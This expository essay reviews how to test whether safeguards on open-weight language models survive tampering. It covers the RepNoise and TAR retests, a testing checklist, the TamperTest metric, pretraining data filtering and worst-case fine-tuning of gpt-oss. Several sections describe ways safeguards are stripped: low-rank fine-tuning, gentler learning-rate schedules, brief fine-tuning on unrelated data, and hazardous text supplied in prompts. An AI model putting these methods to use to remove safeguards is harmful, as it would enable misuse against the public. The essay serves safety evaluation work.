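A test must show that a skilled attacker with a stated budget and tools can't remove the safeguard, even in the best of many attempts, and that the protected model is still useful. Qi and colleagues drew this standard from their retest of RepNoise and TAR. No safeguard for open-weight models meets it against every way of changing a model. Filtering hazardous text out of the training data has come closest, but the evidence covers only one subject, and the safeguard fails if a prompt supplies the missing knowledge.

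### Careless users and determined attackers

Qi and colleagues distinguish two goals a developer may have for a safeguard that is hard to remove. Average-case safety concerns whether ordinary users who fine-tune a model lose its safeguards by accident. Worst-case security concerns whether any adversary can remove them on purpose.

A safeguard can protect well against accidental damage and not at all against a deliberate attack. Starting fine-tuning with small steps prevented most of the damage to Llama-2's safety when the training data was harmless, but an attacker can leave the small steps out.

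For misuse, the most successful attacker matters far more than the typical one. If 1,000 people fine-tune a released model and its safeguard survives in 999 cases, its average-case safety is excellent, but the thousandth person can publish the altered weights for everyone else to download. Thousands of open-weight language models that people have fine-tuned to disable safeguards are already available, according to *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* (Casper, O'Brien and colleagues, 2026). Qi and colleagues still count protection against accidents as progress, provided the developer says that this is all it offers.

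### A rating like a safe's

Qi and colleagues compare a good security claim to the rating of a burglary-resistant safe. A TL-15 rating certifies that a safe can withstand an expert attacker who uses a limited set of common burglary tools for 15 minutes. Someone with more time or other tools might still open the safe, but because the rating specifies the attacker, the tools and the time, a buyer knows what the test covered and another laboratory can repeat it.

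A similar claim for a model might be that its safeguard survives 500 steps of fine-tuning, full or low-rank, at any learning rate and on any data. Tamirisa and colleagues narrowed their claim for TAR to hundreds of steps, but a rating like the safe's would also have to exclude low-rank adaptation, a common tool. RepNoise's designers also left out a limit. They tested a reasonable range of learning rates but didn't include that range in their description of the attacker.

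Fifteen minutes is useful to the owner of a safe because an alarm may bring the police in that time. But nobody interrupts a person attacking a downloaded model, so a limit on steps matters only because of what those steps cost the attacker.

### Attacks made for the defence

The standard also requires *adaptive* attacks, which the tester designs for the particular defence. The researchers know that ordinary attacks aren't enough from experience with adversarial examples, which are inputs with small changes that make a classifier go wrong. In 2018 Anish Athalye, Nicholas Carlini and David Wagner examined nine new defences against such inputs and found that seven worked by making gradients useless to an attacker. They got around six of the seven completely and the other partly. Carlini also co-wrote the Princeton retest.

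TAR looks like a similar case. Qi and colleagues studied why other attacks had failed, and this led them to the gentler schedule that beat it. A long list of ready-made attacks would not have led them there. But an adaptive test depends on the tester's skill and effort, so a pass shows only that these testers did not break the safeguard.

### What an average can hide

According to Qi and colleagues, 20 of the 28 attacks in TAR's original average used the same fine-tuning approach on one biology dataset with different settings, and the other eight used three other datasets. The two low-rank attacks that got past the safeguard therefore barely affected the average.

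The mean in the earlier invented example was 28%, which isn't a good average because 20 near-copies of one attack outweigh everything else. If full and low-rank fine-tuning counted equally, the mean would be 45%. Even that would be a poor guide to security, because an attacker can choose the method and would get 65%.

The revised paper has the same difficulty, though less severely. It reports a mean biology score of 35.2% after 26 attacks, up from 28.1% before them. The mean would be nearly the same, 34.6%, if four attacks had restored the original 70.5% and the other 22 had had no effect. The paper includes a chart with the score for each attack, so a reader can look for weak spots, but each of those scores is itself a mean over three runs. If one run fully restored the score and two had no effect, the mean would be about 42%, which could be mistaken for a partial recovery.

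Too few repeated runs can also give false confidence. If an attack fails five times out of five, its true success rate could still be as high as 45%, because an attack with that rate has a 5% chance of failing five times in a row. To rule out a success rate above 5% with the same confidence, a tester needs 59 failures in a row. At roughly an hour per attack, that takes two and a half days on one chip, which is feasible for a developer about to release a model.

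### The checklist

Qi and colleagues end with five pieces of advice for anyone who tests a safeguard:

1. Repeat each attack with different random seeds and report the worst result, because a defender can't choose the attacker's seed.
2. Use attack software that many people have used and tested.
3. Either limit the claim to attacks that the safeguard reliably withstands or test the whole range. For fine-tuning, that range includes the learning rate, the number of steps, the data, the warm-up and the choice between full and low-rank training.
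4. Run a broad set of ordinary tests for usefulness and safety, to find side effects.
5. Before claiming that a model has unlearned something, check whether a different prompt format changes the result, and whether fine-tuning on unrelated data brings the ability back.

The third item takes by far the most computing time. Five learning rates, four lengths of attack, three warm-ups, four datasets and two kinds of fine-tuning make 480 combinations. At an hour per run, running each combination five times would take 100 days on one chip. A large company could easily do that with a hundred chips, but a university group probably couldn't. For most researchers, the practical choice is to make a smaller claim.

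The checklist doesn't say how many repeats are enough, what score counts as a failure, or who should do the testing. The last omission seems to matter a great deal. Casper and colleagues note in their review that designers often report resistance to thousands of harmful training examples or more, but that when other researchers attack these methods, the best ones last for several hundred steps. Henderson, from Princeton, and Dan Hendrycks, one of TAR's designers, co-wrote the review, so this isn't only the critics' view.

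### A criterion for unlearning

Both safeguards failed the last check on the list, which, like the retest, relies on the argument that training on unrelated text can't restore knowledge that is gone.

A fine-tuning test can disprove a safeguard's durability but can't prove it. A model that doesn't recover the knowledge may have lost it, or the tester may have used the wrong data or too low a learning rate. One recovery is enough to show that the knowledge remained, so the TAR model's recovery after fine-tuning on harmless biology counts for more than its failure to recover after fine-tuning on economics.

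A model might recover a hazardous ability because the supposedly unrelated training text taught it some of the missing knowledge, since harmless biology is fairly close to hazardous biology. The best evidence against this explanation comes from a 2024 study by Jakub Łucki and others, who worked on a model treated with RMU, an unlearning method that disturbs a model's hidden states for hazardous text. Fine-tuning on only ten unrelated examples restored most of the hazardous ability, and ten examples are too few to teach a model virology.

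Another possibility is that the training repaired the model's general ability to answer questions. This probably happened with TAR, whose second version often wrote nonsense about ordinary biology. But a model that can answer questions and knows nothing about the subject should score about 25% on a four-option test, so a score above 60% requires some knowledge of the subject.

The most troublesome alternative is that the model works out the answers. Multiple-choice questions often contain clues, such as one option that is longer or more specific than the others, and a model with good general knowledge of biology can eliminate some options. In *Deep Ignorance*, O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) built two subsets of the WMDP biology questions to limit such shortcuts.

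As a control, researchers could give the same unrelated training to a model that never learned the subject. If its score also rises, the recovery doesn't prove that knowledge survived. O'Brien and colleagues have published suitable models, which they trained from scratch with and without text on the subject.

Unlearning is also different from durability. A safeguard that hid knowledge so well that recovering it cost millions of dollars would be durable, even though the model had unlearned nothing. A model could also lack the knowledge entirely but be taught it for little money. The criterion tests what a developer may say about a model's knowledge, so judging durability still requires an estimate of the attacker's costs.

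### Following a model through the attack

Most tests measure a model before an attack and after it. Dahlgren and Muhamed (2026), in *TamperTest*, propose measuring it along the way. They fine-tune each model for 500 steps and test it at the start and after every 100 steps. Safety is the share of WMDP biology questions the model gets wrong, and capability is its average accuracy on three general tests. They multiply the two at each point and add up the results over the attack, which gives the *tamper resistance integral*:

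$$\text{TRI}=\int_0^T \text{Safety}(t)\cdot\text{Capability}(t)\;dt$$

Here $t$ is the training step and $T$ is the length of the attack. The published values are all below 1, so Dahlgren and Muhamed presumably divide by $T$. Multiplying matters because a model that answers every question with nonsense would be safe but useless, and its product would be zero.

The integral measures how long a safeguard delays an attacker. Suppose the product starts at 0.5 and falls to 0.2 when the safeguard fails. Over 500 steps, a model that holds for 400 gets 0.44 and one that fails after 50 gets 0.23, although an attacker who completes all 500 steps ends up with the same model in both cases.

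Dahlgren and Muhamed applied four attacks, each with different training data, to 11 models. These are some of the results:

| Model | Protection against tampering | TRI |
|---|---|---|
| Phi-3-Mini | None | 0.358 |
| Llama-3-8B | Latent adversarial training | 0.321 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | None | 0.316 |
| Llama-3-8B | Representation rerouting | 0.297 |
| Llama-3-8B | TAR | 0.145 |

Latent adversarial training disturbs a model's hidden states while teaching it to behave well anyway. Representation rerouting pushes the hidden states for harmful text away from their original values.

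A high integral doesn't show that a safeguard works, because a model with no safeguard got the top score. A model that never knew much hazardous biology will also score well.

The differences among the Llama models are mostly too small to mean anything. The model with latent adversarial training beat the unprotected model by 0.005, but changing the batch size from 8 to 4 moved the unprotected model's score by 0.022. The unprotected model is also a later release than the protected ones. Each benchmark had 100 questions, which gives a margin of error of up to 10 points on an accuracy score, and the researchers report no repeated runs.

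Across the attacks, TAR averaged 0.917 on safety and 0.144 on capability. The safety score means that it answered only about 8% of the biology questions correctly, when guessing would give 25%, so the model was evidently not producing usable answers.

Dahlgren and Muhamed call this safety at the expense of functionality. Tamirisa and colleagues had seen the same thing and found it acceptable, because they argued that keeping the model useful during an attack is the attacker's problem. If misuse is the only concern, a model that breaks under attack is a success, and the integral wrongly counts it as a failure. But Tamirisa and colleagues admit that an innocent user whose data includes some of the forbidden subject would also end up with a poor model.

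TamperTest is a useful shared test because it runs the same attacks on every model and tracks side effects. But it falls well short of the Princeton standard because all the attacks use full fine-tuning at one learning rate, nobody adapted them to a particular defence, and the final score averages the results across attacks.

### Keeping the knowledge out

O'Brien and colleagues, mostly at the research group EleutherAI and the UK AI Security Institute, tried to stop a model from learning hazardous biology by filtering its *pretraining* data, the text that a base model learns from.

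Their filter first searches each document for terms from a list that a language model compiled from 24,453 documents on hazardous biology. Documents with at least two of these terms, about 8% of the total, go to a small classifier, which decides whether they are about hazardous biology. Because the classifier read so few documents, filtering used less than 1% of the computation needed for training. In a stricter version, the researchers skipped the classifier and dropped every document with at least two of the terms.

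They then trained several models with 6.9 billion weights on 550 billion tokens each, some with the filter and some without. The filtered models did poorly on the biology test but about as well as the unfiltered one on unrelated subjects. They also substantially resisted up to 10,000 steps of fine-tuning on 300 million tokens of hazardous biology text, which O'Brien and colleagues report is more than ten times what safeguards added after pretraining withstood in their tests.

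This is the most impressive result so far, and it makes sense under the unlearning criterion. There is no hidden knowledge to bring back, so an attacker has to find the material and teach it to the model. The training doesn't take much compute, though. By a common rule of thumb, training takes six operations per weight for each token, so the largest attack needed about $1.2\times10^{19}$ operations. The chip assumed in the estimate for TAR would take three and a half hours at full speed, and perhaps ten in practice. Casper and colleagues similarly estimate that attacks of thousands of steps may cost tens of dollars. They add that nobody knows how hard it would be for an attacker to get suitable training text.

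O'Brien and colleagues acknowledge that a filtered model can still use hazardous information that someone puts in its prompt, for example through a search tool. Combining the filter with representation rerouting, also called circuit breaking, helped with this. But none of the defences they tested, alone or together, withstood an attack that used both fine-tuning and supplied documents.

The experiment was also small. The unfiltered model scored only about 50% on the WMDP biology questions, compared with about 70% for Llama-3-8B, so its score had less room to fall. Filtering may work differently in a larger model that can infer more from the remaining data. It has to happen before pretraining, so it can't protect an existing model.

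Casper and colleagues conclude that filtering training data can keep out knowledge of a whole scientific field, but hasn't worked well for simpler tendencies such as toxicity or willingness to comply with harmful requests. It would therefore not replace the refusals that the first-token explanation is about. They also note that OpenAI found one form of filtering ineffective for its open-weight model, gpt-oss, and that developers rarely publish enough detail to explain why results differ.

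### Does any protection meet the standard?

Some protections support a narrow claim of durability. TAR slows full fine-tuning on biology for about 500 steps, but it makes the model much less useful. Pretraining filters do much better, resisting fine-tuning for 10,000 steps, and O'Brien and colleagues reported the attack budget and known failures, which are both on the checklist. But they designed the method they tested, and given this field's history, there is good reason to wait for others to attack it.

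Showing that a safeguard resists fine-tuning addresses only part of the danger. *Beyond Harmful Fine-Tuning* (2026) and *Open-Weight LLM Fine-Tuning Defenses Are Susceptible to Simple Attacks* (Kuo, Smith and Yadav, 2026) both found that protections against fine-tuning can fail without any fine-tuning. Casper and colleagues say that no existing test framework covers the full range of ways to tamper with a model. For now, a developer who publishes a model's weights should assume that someone will remove its safeguards.

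### Measuring the model without its safeguards

If a developer expects its safeguards to fail, it can estimate how much harm the model could do without them. OpenAI did this before it released gpt-oss in August 2025, as Eric Wallace and colleagues at the company describe in *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs* (2025). They fine-tuned the model, as an attacker might, to be as capable as possible in biology and hacking, using web browsing for biology and a coding environment for hacking. The fine-tuned model was less capable than OpenAI's o3, a closed model that the company had rated below its "High" risk level in both areas. It might have been slightly more capable in biology than other open-weight models. OpenAI said these results contributed to its decision to release gpt-oss.

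This approach assumes the safeguards will fail, so it doesn't test whether they are durable. It does meet parts of the standard that most academic tests don't, because the attackers had expert skill, a large budget and knowledge of the model. The weakness is that OpenAI was testing its own product. The result may also become outdated, because people can combine the published weights with better tools and training methods in later years.

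The Safety Gap Toolkit, which Ann-Kathrin Dombrowski and others published in 2025, lets outsiders make a similar comparison. It removes a model's safeguards in several ways and measures the gap in dangerous capability between the protected and unprotected versions. The researchers tested Llama-3 and Qwen-2.5 models with 0.5 billion to 405 billion weights and found that the gap grew with model size.

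Even if every model refused equally well, we would expect removing safeguards to add more risk in more capable models. In an invented example, a small model can correctly answer 40% of hazardous questions and a large one 80%, and both refuse 95% of the time. With their safeguards, they correctly answer 2% and 4% of the questions, a difference of two percentage points. Without safeguards, the difference is 40 points. Testing only the protected models would miss nearly all of the larger model's added risk.

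But the toolkit doesn't remove the problems Qi and colleagues found. Casper and colleagues point out that neither it nor a similar framework fully deals with sensitivity to training settings, the way testers question the model, or the variety of possible attacks. A weak attack would make the gap look smaller than it is. Casper and colleagues also knew of no frontier open-weight model other than gpt-oss whose developer had reported adversarial fine-tuning tests before release.
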